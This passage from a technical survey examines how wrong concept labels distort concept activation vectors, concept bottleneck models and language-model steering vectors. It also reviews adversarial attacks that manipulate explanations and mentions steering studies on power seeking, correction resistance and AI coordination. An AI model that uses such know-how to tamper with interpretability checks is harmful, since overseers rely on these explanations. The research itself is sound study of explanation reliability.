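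They then replaced the random images with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" was now most similar to the one for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two vectors used the same comparison images. They concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores for the medical concepts. The experts' labels may have been correct throughout, since only the comparison images changed.

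### Random errors shorten the vector

Some analysts skip the classifier and use the difference of means, which is the average activation of the "present" images minus the average activation of the "absent" images. The effect of label errors on this vector is easy to work out. Let $\mu_1$ be the average activation for images with the concept and $\mu_0$ the average for images without it. If the data are balanced and each label is flipped with probability $\gamma$, a share $\gamma$ of each labelled group belongs in the other one. The expected difference is then

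$$\big[(1-\gamma)\mu_1 + \gamma\mu_0\big] - \big[(1-\gamma)\mu_0 + \gamma\mu_1\big] = (1-2\gamma)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The vector becomes shorter but points in the same direction. TCAV uses only the sign of $S$, so the shortening by itself doesn't change any score.

Whether or not the data are balanced, the factor is $1 - q_1 - q_0$, where $q_1$ is the share of "present" images that lack the concept and $q_0$ is the share of "absent" images that have it. This assumes that the mislabeled images are typical of their kind. For the rare concept discussed earlier, 51% of the "present" labels and 0.6% of the "absent" labels were false, which gives a factor of about 0.48. Because the factor is positive, the vector still points the right way on average.

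Randomly flipped labels can shift the boundary that linear discriminant analysis finds, but they don't change its direction if both groups have the same spread. A CAV uses only the direction. Other linear classifiers don't have such a general guarantee.

Random errors make the concept direction harder to estimate. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference between the two group means has covariance $\Sigma_1/n_1 + \Sigma_0/n_0$, where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the covariances of the groups and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of examples. Random flips shorten the difference vector without reducing the scatter perpendicular to it, so the same scatter changes its direction more. To return to the original precision, an analyst needs $1/(1-2\gamma)^2$ times as many examples, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of labels flipped.

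| Noise rate $\gamma$ | Remaining length | Examples needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.8 times as many |
| 0.3 | 40% | 6.3 times as many |
| 0.4 | 20% | 25 times as many |

For example, suppose a layer has one axis for stripes and another for grass, each with a value of 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it isn't. Half of the images show grass, whether or not they show stripes. With 30 images labeled striped and 30 labeled not striped, the share of grassy images typically differs between the groups by about 0.13 by chance, which tilts a "striped" vector of length 1 by about 7 degrees. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the vector's length along the stripe axis is only 0.4, and the same chance difference tilts it by about 18 degrees. Using about 190 images per group would bring the typical tilt back to 7 degrees. Real layers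 have hundreds or thousands of axes on which the averages can differ by chance, so the tilt would usually be larger.

### Systematic errors turn the vector

Now suppose that stripes and grass each occur in half of the images, independently of each other. Suppose also that the labeller recognises every striped image but marks 40% of the unstriped grassy images as striped, perhaps because blades of grass look like stripes.

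| Image | Labelled "striped" | Labelled "not striped" |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes and grass | 25% | 0% |
| Stripes, no grass | 25% | 0% |
| Grass, no stripes | 10% | 15% |
| Neither | 0% | 25% |
| Total | 60% | 40% |

Of the 60 images labelled "striped", 50 (83%) have stripes and 35 (58%) have grass. Of the other 40, none have stripes and 15 (37.5%) have grass. The difference between the two groups' means is therefore (0.83, 0.21) on the stripe and grass axes, a tilt of about 14 degrees towards grass. With unlimited data, this tilt would remain even though only 10% of the labels are wrong, whereas flipping 30% of the labels at random would cause no tilt.

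A tilt of 14 degrees is harmless for some classes but misleading for others. If stripes raise the zebra score much more than grass does, $S$ is positive for zebras with either the correct vector or the tilted one. But suppose a "sheep" score rises with grass and doesn't depend on stripes. Its gradient is (0, 1), so the tilted vector gives $S = 0.21$ for every sheep photograph. The TCAV score for "striped" is then 1, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that stripes make the network more likely to recognise a sheep.

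With correct labels, $S$ would be near zero for all of these photographs, and its sign would depend on which examples the analyst drew. The score would jump between 0 and 1 from run to run, and the t-test result would probably not be significant. The systematic error makes the result more stable and, with enough examples, statistically significant.

The analyst could notice the problem by also fitting a CAV for grass. In this example, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.24 instead of 0. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing related concepts this way, but it only helps if the analyst thinks to test grass.

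### A vector learned without a single correct example

*Probing the Probes* describes an experiment close to an extreme case of systematic label error. The researchers fitted ordinary CAVs for 148 kinds of objects, such as horses, cars and buildings, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each CAV. They then fitted a second CAV whose "present" examples were 50 images without the object that the classifier had wrongly marked as "present", so all of its "present" labels were wrong.

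On new images, the ordinary CAVs were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 74% for the CAVs trained without any correct "present" examples. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would score 50%. A horse detector could presumably reach 74% by recognising fields and fences. An analyst who saw 74% accuracy for "horse" would have little reason to suspect that the training set contained no horses.

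The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV was 0.62 (an angle of about 52 degrees). The CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary CAV's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. But they chose the false positives because the first classifier gave them high scores, so a vector trained to pick out such images would resemble the first classifier's vector to some extent anyway. The accuracy of 74% is therefore stronger evidence than the similarity of 0.62.

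### Correct labels can give a misleading vector

A CAV can also point partly towards another concept even when every label is correct. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with Elements, the synthetic dataset of shapes. In one version, triangles could be any colour, but no other shape could be red. They trained a network on these images and tested what influenced its score for "striped triangles".

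Colour has no role in that class, but "red" got a high TCAV score, as did "striped" and "triangle". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it hadn't simply learned to look for red. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the high score for "red" to entanglement, meaning that one vector represents several concepts. In this case, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers.

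The direction of a concept's influence can also change between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured this consistency with a score that is 1 if the influence has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split. The score averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, but 23% of the individual scores on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower.

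These experiments tested correlated concepts and the choice of layer, not label errors. But label errors that depend on whether grass is in the image can produce the same tilted vector as a real correlation between stripes and grass. An analyst who finds that two CAVs are similar therefore can't tell from the vectors alone whether the similarity comes from the labels, the example images or the network's representation.

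### Does the difference of means find a better direction?

A classifier's weights can separate two groups well without pointing from one group's centre to the other's. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to distractors, variations in the activations that are unrelated to the concept. Suppose stripes move an image to the right in the space of activations, while changes in lighting move it up and to the right. A classifier can separate the groups better by tilting its weights away from the lighting direction, so the resulting CAV no longer points straight to the right.

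Their alternative, the pattern-based CAV, asks how the activations change with the label, instead of how to predict the label from the activations:

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, c)}{\operatorname{var}(c)}$$

For yes-or-no labels, this has the same direction as the difference of means. It needs no tuning and doesn't depend on how the activations are scaled.

Pahde and colleagues compared the methods using concepts they could add or remove. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset, brightened some hand x-rays, and drew synthetic birds whose class depended on a single body part. The change in activations when a concept was added to an image gave them the true direction. The pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than the classifiers' weights were, in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three datasets.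 The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, so choosing the CAV with the highest accuracy would have given the worse direction.

Pahde and colleagues tested distractors rather than wrong labels, but the difference of means also has an advantage when some labels are wrong. The classifiers in *Probing the Probes* separated their 100 training images perfectly for every concept, because the layer had far more activations than there were images. Such classifiers can usually fit wrong labels perfectly too, so mislabelled images may strongly affect their weights. In the difference of means, one mislabelled image among 50 makes up only a fiftieth of its group's average.

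The advantage doesn't extend to systematic errors. The 14-degree tilt towards grass was calculated for the difference of means, so a pattern-based CAV would have it too.

### Putting uncertainty into the explanation

An analyst who knows that some concept scores are unreliable can give them less weight in the explanation. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) proposes Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations (U-ACE), a method that does this without human concept labels. CLIP scores how well each image matches a phrase for each concept, and U-ACE estimates how well the network's own activations can reproduce these scores.

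For concept $k$, let $\cos\theta_k$ be CLIP's similarity between the image and the phrase, and $\cos\alpha_k$ the best match that any direction in the network's activations achieves with CLIP's scores over the whole set of images. U-ACE gives the concept an estimated activation $m_k$ and an error $s_k$:

$$m_k = \cos\theta_k \cos\alpha_k, \qquad s_k = \sin\theta_k \sin\alpha_k$$

If CLIP's similarity is 0.3 and the match is good, with $\cos\alpha_k = 0.9$, then the activation $m_k$ is 0.27 and the error $s_k$ is 0.42. If the match is poor, with $\cos\alpha_k = 0.2$, the activation falls to 0.06 and the error rises to 0.93. U-ACE then fits a linear model that predicts the network's class scores from the concept activations. It assumes in advance that a concept with a large average error probably has a weight near zero, so stronger evidence in the data is needed for that concept to appear important.

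This matters most when the list of concepts is long. Piratla and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which only one concept is relevant. With ordinary linear regression, the probability that this concept ranks first falls exponentially as irrelevant concepts are added. U-ACE gives the relevant concept a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.

U-ACE deals with errors that come from concepts that are ambiguous, hard to see or missing from the network's activations, but it can miss systematic mistakes by CLIP. Suppose CLIP's "boat" score responds to water instead of boats, and the network represents water well. The network's activations will then match CLIP's scores closely, so $\cos\alpha_k$ will be high. U-ACE will report a small error for "boat" even though the score is wrong, because it measures only how well the network's activations match CLIP's scores.

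### Concept vectors in language models

Researchers use the same kind of vector to control language models, a method called steering. They collect pairs of responses to a prompt, one that shows a behaviour such as flattery and one that doesn't, and subtract the average activation for the responses without the behaviour from the average for those with it. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less likely. Programs often generate the examples, so it's possible that nobody has checked whether each response is labelled correctly.

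Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested the effects of label errors directly, using three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours, including power seeking and a preference for immediate rewards. For each behaviour, they fitted a vector to 800 pairs of responses and tested it on another 200. They then damaged up to 40% of the training pairs by swapping the two labels, replacing the responses with random characters, or inserting pairs for a different behaviour.

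Swapped labels barely changed the vector's direction but made it much shorter, as expected from the factor $1-2\gamma$. Random characters shortened it less, also as expected, because a meaningless pair adds nothing to the difference on average, while a swapped pair cancels out a correct one. If 40% of the pairs are bad, the expected length is 60% of the original with random characters and 20% with swapped labels.

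Swapping more than about 20% of the pairs weakened steering considerably for most behaviours. Anderson and colleagues had chosen the steering strength for the clean vector and kept it fixed, so the shorter vector that resulted from swapping had less effect. With 800 pairs, the vector's direction was still accurate enough. They point out that retuning the strength would make steering almost unaffected by this kind of error.

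Mixing in pairs from another behaviour did turn the vector. If a share $\epsilon$ of the pairs come from a behaviour whose own vector is $u'$, the expected result is $(1-\epsilon)u + \epsilon u'$ instead of $u$. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction had a cosine similarity of −0.67. If all the vectors were equally long, replacing 30% of the coordination pairs with correction-resistance pairs would turn the coordination vector by about 24 degrees. Replacing them with power-seeking pairs, whose vector had a similarity of 0.80 with the coordination vector, would turn it by only about 11 degrees. In the experiments, such pairs also made the model show more of the inserted behaviour, which swapped labels wouldn't do.

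A robust average, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre of their group, reduced much of the damage. For swapped labels, it worked mainly by restoring the vector's length, and it brought steering close to the level of the clean vector except when 40% of the pairs were wrong. It was less reliable when the inserted behaviour resembled the intended one, because the bad examples then lay among the good ones. Most of the other robust averages that Anderson and colleagues tried didn't help.

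### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to remove irrelevant information from the activations before fitting a vector. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. They select the features whose averages differ most between the two groups of examples, relative to the spread within each group. They then multiply these features by 10 to 100 and fit the vector to the reconstructed activations.

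The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts per concept. The success rate is the number of additional answers that show the desired behaviour after steering, divided by 50.

| Concept | Classifier | Classifier, denoised | Difference of means | Difference of means, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattery) | 10% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Accepting correction | 6% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
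| Immediate rewards | 14% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Positive product reviews | 18% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| Left-leaning political speech | 12% | 22% | 20% | 36% |
| Positive tweets | −2% | 8% | −2% | 2% |

Denoising helped in every case, by 2 to 16 percentage points. One answer is worth 2 points, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tried up to 35 combinations of settings for the denoised vectors, which gave them more opportunities to do well. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, most gains were 4 points or less, and one result became slightly worse.

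The noise in this study consists of irrelevant features, such as a text's topic, and the labels may all be correct. The method uses those labels to decide which features to amplify. If the model that wrote the "flattering" examples tends to make them longer, features for length will also differ between the groups. The method may then amplify those features too, so denoising could make a systematic error worse.

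### When the name is wrong

Sparse autoencoders and individual neurons give researchers thousands of features without concept labels, so somebody has to name them afterwards. Language models now do much of this work. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes a common procedure in which a language model reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and suggests a description, such as "legal clauses".

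The error here is in the name, not in the label of an example. A wrong name doesn't change the neuron or the direction of a vector, and it can be replaced without fitting anything again. But it misleads readers in the same way as a bad CAV. Names can be wrong because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, while the procedure usually gives each neuron a single description. The language model may also choose a name that is too general, or a different name when the prompt changes.

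Researchers often test a name by giving it to a second language model, which predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word of a new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. When Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 name all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 names, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or higher. A good name can get a low score if the second model is poor at predicting responses. Feldhus and Kopf also warn that a high score may reflect the second model's skill at matching patterns instead of the quality of the name.

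Other tests change the network's activations. If a feature named "legal clauses" really represents them, strengthening it should make the model write more legal language. These tests check the feature's effect on the output, which can differ from what the texts that activate it suggest.

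## How do models trained on wrong labels hold up in use?

People can correct a concept bottleneck model's concepts while using it, but corrections help less if the model learned from wrong labels. Even with every concept corrected, Park and colleagues' CUB model identified only 53.1% of birds after training at 40% noise, compared with 99.8% after training on clean labels.

A model trained on correct labels can still make errors in use. It may misjudge the concepts in an unclear photograph, or someone may alter the photograph to change the concepts the model reports. The studies of these two problems discussed below used models trained without added label errors, so they don't directly test whether wrong labels make either problem worse.

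### Why correcting every concept isn't enough

Once a person has corrected all 112 concepts, any remaining mistake comes from the answer predictor $f$, because $f$ no longer receives anything from the concept predictor $g$. At noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, fully corrected models identified 98.4%, 95.7% and 89.4% of birds. Accuracy then falls steeply, and at 40% noise a fully corrected model is less accurate than the clean model without any corrections, which identified 74.3%.

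In independent training, $f$ learns each species from the concept labels of about 30 photographs, so flipped labels damage it directly. Suppose $f$ averaged these labels for each species and chose the species whose averages best fit the corrected concepts. For two species that differ in five concepts, the chance of ranking the wrong one higher would be about 0.3% at 20% noise, 5.5% at 30% and 23% at 40%. A real $f$ learns differently, but from the same few photographs. Park and colleagues don't say whether they also flipped species labels in this test, though wrong species labels did little harm on their own.

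CUB's voted labels give every bird of a species the same concepts. If Park and colleagues used these labels as corrections, $f$ receives the same input for every fully corrected photograph of a species, so it gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. An accuracy of 53.1% would then mean that $f$ correctly identifies about 106 of the 200 species and misidentifies every bird of the other 94, even after a birdwatcher has corrected every concept.

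Corrections can also fail when joint training puts too little weight on the concept loss. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained $g$ and $f$ jointly on CUB without added noise. When they gave $f$ the true concepts, it identified 99.5% of birds, so joint training doesn't rule out useful corrections. On drawings of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes, they reduced the weight $\lambda$ of the concept loss from 1 to 0.01. The model still classified 99.6% of the drawings correctly, but its concept values matched the labels only 51.6% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would. Correcting every concept by giving $f$ the true values lowered its accuracy to 23.3%, compared with 20% for guessing.

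Wrong labels can produce results similar to those of a small $\lambda$, though the two are different problems. Park and colleagues' joint model still identified half of the birds at 40% noise, although its concept accuracy was only 57.3%. We might expect corrections to help such a model very little, or even to harm it. Their intervention results don't settle this, because they ran their main experiments on independently trained models.

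Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also describe a test that could warn users of the problem. They train the same model several times and pair the $g$ from one run with the $f$ from another. If the scores mean what their names suggest, the parts should be interchangeable. On CUB, swapping lowered average accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. On the shapes with $\lambda = 0.01$, it lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 20.5%, because the model had encoded the answer in the concept scores differently in each run. The test doesn't need concept labels, but it could miss systematic label errors, since every run would learn the same wrong meaning.

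### Which concept should a person correct first?

Nobody wants to check 112 concepts for each bird, so the order matters. The simplest rule chooses concepts at random. The uncertainty rule starts with the concepts whose scores are closest to 0.5. The influence rule starts with the concepts that contribute most to the scores of all the classes. For a linear $f$, the influence of concept $j$ is

$$I_j = \hat{c}_j \sum_s |w_{s,j}|$$

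In the earlier raven photograph, these rules pick different concepts to check first. The model gave the photograph 0.2 for "large" and 0.9 for both "black wings" and "black beak", and predicted "crow". The weights for "large" are 2 and −1, a difference of 3, so its influence is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The other two concepts each have an influence of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. The influence rule has the birdwatcher check the wings and beak first, though the model already has them right. The uncertainty rule starts with "large", the only concept whose correction changes the answer to "raven".

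In general, the influence rule tends to overlook concepts that the model has missed, because a concept with a score near zero has almost no influence, however large its weights are. If label noise makes a model predict "absent" too often, these missed concepts are the most important ones to correct.

Park and colleagues found that the uncertainty rule did better than both alternatives. They give exact figures for the random and uncertainty rules on CUB:

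| Noise rate $\gamma$ | No corrections | 5 at random | 5 most uncertain | 10 at random | 10 most uncertain | All 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.3% | 75.6% | 81.8% | 76.8% | 87.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 50.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 82.0% | 95.7% |
| 0.4 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 6.3% | 10.7% | 53.1% |

At 20% noise, ten well-chosen corrections made the model more accurate than the clean model without corrections. Combining the rule with sharpness-aware training, a more robust way of fitting the network, raised accuracy slightly more. At 40% noise, ten corrections helped very little under either rule.

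At 20% noise, correcting ten random concepts raised task accuracy by almost 12 points, even though the model gets 91.6% of its concepts right and ten random concepts therefore include fewer than one mistake on average. This is probably because a correction also strengthens scores that were already on the right side of 0.5. At this noise rate, the ideal score for a concept that is certainly present is only 0.8, and a correction raises it to 1.

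The same compression may explain why the uncertainty rule loses its advantage at 40% noise. In theory, random flips don't change the order of the concepts, because they multiply every score's distance from 0.5 by $1-2\gamma$. But at $\gamma = 0.4$ the distances are only a fifth as large, so small errors in the scores can easily change the order. Park and colleagues' proof that the rule finds the right concepts assumes that scores near 0.5 are the most likely to be wrong and that all concepts have about the same weight in $f$, but a model trained on noisy labels may violate either assumption.

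A confident score can also be wrong. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, that five separately trained concept predictors scored 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 for "grey legs". Four of these scores are too confident to trigger a check under the uncertainty rule, yet the disagreement over leg colour contributed heavily to the uncertainty about the species. The model misclassified the bird as a "shiny cowbird". Comparing several predictors would have revealed the disagreement, but it requires training several models.

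Other rules perform well because they use information that a person wouldn't have. Park and colleagues corrected the five concepts in each class that had lost the most accuracy through noise. At 20% and 30% noise, a single correction could raise task accuracy by about 10 points, and fewer than five often brought the model level with a model trained on clean labels. But they needed such a model to find these concepts. Since they chose the concepts separately for each class, the rule also seems to require knowing the species in advance.

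*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* describes a rule that explicitly uses the correct class to rank concepts. For a linear $f$, it multiplies each concept's weight for that class by the change that would help the class most. For the raven photograph, "large" has a possible gain of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the other two concepts have gains of 0.1 each. On misclassified test images, this rule needed fewer changes to reach the correct answer than one that ranked concepts by weight alone. Because it requires the correct answer, it is better suited to a developer looking for the cause of a known mistake than to a birdwatcher who doesn't know the species. It also sets each concept to the value that $f$ associates with the class, which may not match the photograph. If noisy labels have given "grey back" a negative weight for a grey-backed sparrow, the rule will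 wrongly change that concept to "absent".

### When the person is wrong

Park and colleagues also replaced randomly chosen concepts with incorrect values. After a few such mistakes, models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy, while those trained on noisy labels lost much more on both CUB and AwA2.

Compressed scores are one possible explanation. At 40% noise, the ideal score for a concept that is certainly present is 0.6, only 0.1 above the midpoint. A person who wrongly marks a concept as absent sets its score to 0, which is 0.5 below the midpoint. If all the concepts have equal weight, this single mistake cancels the evidence from five correct predictions. In an ideal model trained on clean labels, it would cancel only one. The weights of $f$ probably matter too, because noise gives large weights to unrelated concepts, so a mistake about one of them can change the answer.

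People who make mistakes can also make the concept values less accurate on average. Out of ten randomly chosen concepts, the model gets about 0.8 wrong at 20% noise and about 1.5 wrong at 40%. CUB's original crowdworkers agreed with the voted labels about 82% of the time, so by the same standard they would get about 1.8 wrong. Replacing randomly chosen model predictions with theirs would therefore lower concept accuracy even at the highest noise rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the workers, because the vote can be wrong about a particular photograph. An experienced birdwatcher would also do better than they did.

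A good rule for choosing which concepts people correct is more valuable when people make mistakes. A worker who is right 82% of the time will improve a score that is close to 0.5 because the model is guessing, but will probably make it worse if the model is right 98% of the time. However, people and models may struggle with the same concepts, such as a hidden tail or a buff belly, and then the worker's accuracy on the uncertain concepts will be below 82%. Workers can help by skipping concepts they can't see.

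### Wrong concept predictions at test time

Suppose now that the training labels were fine and $g$ simply misjudges a new photograph. How much this matters depends on how $f$ combines the scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* proposes replacing the linear layer with prototypes. Each class $s$ has a list $p_s$ of concepts that should be present (1) or absent (0), and the model chooses the class with the smallest distance

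$$d(\hat{c}, p_s) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} |\hat{c}_j - p_{s,j}|$$

The researchers compared this prototype classifier with a linear one on CUB, on Derm7pt (skin lesions with seven medical concepts) and on RIVAL10 (everyday objects and animals with 18 concepts). Without added errors, the linear classifier was 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate on all three. When they moved some of the scores to the wrong side of 0.5, the prototype classifier was more accurate, especially with many errors.

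An example with two species that differ in five concepts shows why. If a linear layer gives one concept a weight of 3 and the other four a weight of 0.5 each, an error in the first concept outweighs the other four by 3 to 2, and the layer chooses the wrong species. The prototypes count every concept equally, so they still choose the right one. But if three of the lightly weighted concepts are wrong instead, the linear layer chooses the right species, by 3.5 to 1.5, while the prototypes choose the wrong one.

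Equal votes work well when every concept is equally likely to be wrong, as in this experiment. The mistakes of models trained on noisy labels are spread much less evenly across concepts. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a minority of concepts accounted for most of the lost accuracy, and these included the most heavily weighted ones. A prototype classifier might cope well with such mistakes because it relies less on these concepts. But it also has to learn its prototypes from $g$'s predictions, and the researchers didn't test it on noisy training labels.

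The prototype classifier resists both harmful and helpful changes. It needed slightly more corrections than the linear classifier to fix a misclassified image when both used the rule based on possible gain.

Both classifiers can also give no answer when an image fits no class well. The researchers set the distance threshold for this with conformal prediction, which should include the right class in the answer for at least 95% of new images, provided that these resemble the images used to set the threshold. On CUB, the prototype classifier gave no answer for 53.3% of test photographs and the linear one for 29.5%. Their answers therefore included the right species for at most 47% and 71% of the photographs, well short of 95%. The researchers point out that accuracy on CUB was much lower in testing than in training. If the images used to set the threshold were more like the training images than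 the test images, the 95% guarantee wouldn't apply.

Small mistakes in many concepts may add up. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that disagreement among their five concept predictors averaged 0.033 per concept, compared with 0.305 for the species. They conclude that small disagreements compound in $f$. But part of the difference comes from the scale, because the largest possible value is more than seven times as high for 200 species as for a yes-or-no concept. Photographs with more disagreement about concepts also tended to have more disagreement about the species, with a rank correlation of 0.93, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

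### Do concepts help when the images change?

Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model performed better on new backgrounds than an ordinary network did, but later results are mixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, argue that the results differ because studies change different things and measure the effects differently.

To compare changes under controlled conditions, the researchers used image generators, networks that draw a picture from a list of random numbers. They adapted the generators so that some internal values stood for concepts, 15 for birds and 18 for the objects and animals in RIVAL10. They could then change a picture in two ways. A geometric change shifts the random numbers slightly, so the whole picture varies smoothly. A semantic change switches chosen concepts on or off before the generator draws the picture. An ordinary classifier and a concept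 bottleneck model, both built on the same trained network, classified the pictures before and after each change.

On birds, the bottleneck model's answers changed more often than the ordinary classifier's after both kinds of change. The difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests only when five of the 15 concepts were switched. On RIVAL10, both models' answers almost never changed. Zhang and colleagues made this task harder by adding new classes that resembled the old ones. The bottleneck model then did as well as the ordinary classifier or slightly better after geometric changes and small semantic changes, but became more sensitive to large semantic changes.

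The number of concepts had no consistent effect either. With 27 concepts for RIVAL10, the bottleneck model changed its answer slightly less often than the ordinary classifier after the largest semantic changes (9.3% against 9.4%). With 36 concepts, it did so slightly more often (3.1% against 2.7%).

A changed answer isn't always a mistake in these tests. If the generator redraws a crow with red wings, "crow" may no longer be the right answer, and a model that keeps it may be ignoring the wings. Zhang and colleagues also compared new answers with the one both models initially gave, whether or not it was correct. They therefore measured the stability of the answers rather than their accuracy. Generated pictures may also differ from photographs taken in a new place or with a new camera.

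### Deliberate interference

An attacker may be able to mislead users by changing a model's explanation without changing its answer. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023) made concept bottleneck models report different concepts by altering images too slightly for people to notice. In their example, the model gives an altered knee x-ray the same severity grade as the original but reports a large bone spur that isn't there. A doctor who trusts the explanation might order unnecessary treatment.

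This is possible because many different lists of concepts lead to the same answer. For the earlier photograph that the model classified as a crow, lowering the score for "black wings" from 0.9 to 0.4 gives the crow 1.75 points and the raven 1.7. The model still classifies the bird as a crow, but its list of concepts now marks black wings as absent.

Sinha and colleagues tested up to 500 images from each of three datasets, leaving out those that the model already misclassified or whose concepts it predicted poorly. When they tried to remove concepts that the model had reported, they succeeded this often:

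| Training method | Handwritten digits | CUB | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Two-stage, with altered images | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The last row shows their defence. It trains $g$ alone for the first half of the run, then $g$ and $f$ together. It also trains on altered images with their original concept labels, which teaches the model to predict the same concepts for an image and its altered version. This assumes that the original labels are right.

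Sinha and colleagues conclude that concepts from joint training are less robust than those from sequential training, probably because the joint ones are more likely to depend on spurious correlations with the answer. The table supports this, but another of their x-ray tests doesn't. When they tried to change all the concepts at once, the average change was 1.06 for the sequential model and only 0.57 for the joint one.

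Zhang and colleagues also found that the result depended on the type of test. When they searched for the most damaging changes to generated bird images, the bottleneck model held up better than the ordinary classifier against changes to the generator's random numbers, but worse against changes to its concepts.

An attacker can also target the examples that define a concept activation vector. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge made small changes to the example images without changing the network. These changes could make "scaly" look unimportant for recognising snakes, or make "corgi" look important for recognising honeycombs. Repeating the analysis with 70 sets of random comparison images didn't remove the effect, because every run used the same altered examples. Some of the changes also worked on networks they weren't designed for.

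Random noise in the example images also changed explanations nearly as much as deliberate alterations did. Brown and Kvinge used concept vectors to guide a method that draws pictures of what a neuron responds to, and measured how much these pictures changed. Pictures from two runs with different clean examples differed by 0.26. Pictures made with noisy examples differed from the clean ones by 1.14 to 1.21, and those made with deliberately altered examples by 1.34 to 1.39. An analyst who sees such a large change therefore can't assume that someone caused it on purpose.

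Neither study altered labels, but someone with access to the labels could deliberately turn a "striped" vector towards grass without changing the network's answers. In a concept bottleneck model, wrong concept labels can also change the answers, so someone hiding the tampering would have to keep task accuracy high. Joint training could make this easier, since it can preserve the answers while the concepts get worse.

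### Does label noise make models easier to disturb?

Of the experiments described here, only Park and colleagues' test of mistaken corrections connects wrong training labels with a disturbance at test time. The results suggest that label noise makes $f$ more fragile, but they don't show whether it makes $g$ easier to mislead with an altered image.

In the ideal case, random label noise would not affect how much a photograph must change for a concept to switch from "present" to "absent". Noise moves the concept scores closer to 0.5, so at $\gamma = 0.4$ a score needs to fall by only 0.1 to cross the boundary, compared with 0.5 for a model trained on clean labels. But the scores also respond to the image only a fifth as strongly, so the same change to the photograph would be needed.

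A real network trained on a few thousand photographs could well be more fragile. If it has memorised flipped labels, a small alteration to a photograph may bring it close to a mislabelled example. Systematic errors could be worse, because they teach the network to use the wrong feature. If it has learned to detect water instead of boats, a change of scenery is enough to change its prediction for "boat", even without a deliberate attack.

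Researchers could test this by training models at several noise rates and then testing each one with Sinha and colleagues' alterations. They would need to compare the models only on images whose concepts all of them predict correctly before the alterations. Otherwise, the models trained on noisy labels would look fragile only because they had more concepts wrong to begin with.

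## Can training be made robust to wrong concept labels?

Training can limit how far a model follows labels that conflict with the rest of the data, though it can't reveal which labels are wrong. Researchers have tested two such methods in some detail on concept bottleneck models: concept preference optimization (CPO), which replaces the concept loss, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which changes how the network updates its weights. Each raised task accuracy on CUB by almost five percentage points even without added label errors, so part of their benefit has little to do with noise.

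### Treating a label as a preference

Penaloza and colleagues adapted CPO from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of answers. It requires only that the better answer in each pair be marked, and that answer may still be wrong. Similarly, CPO assumes only that a recorded concept label is usually better than a guess from a model early in training.

For each training photograph, the model draws a value for every concept from its own predictions. If it gives the concept "large" a probability of 0.3, it draws "present" 30% of the time. CPO then treats the recorded label as preferred to the drawn value. The update makes the recorded label more probable if the two differ, but the model learns nothing from that concept in this round if they are the same.

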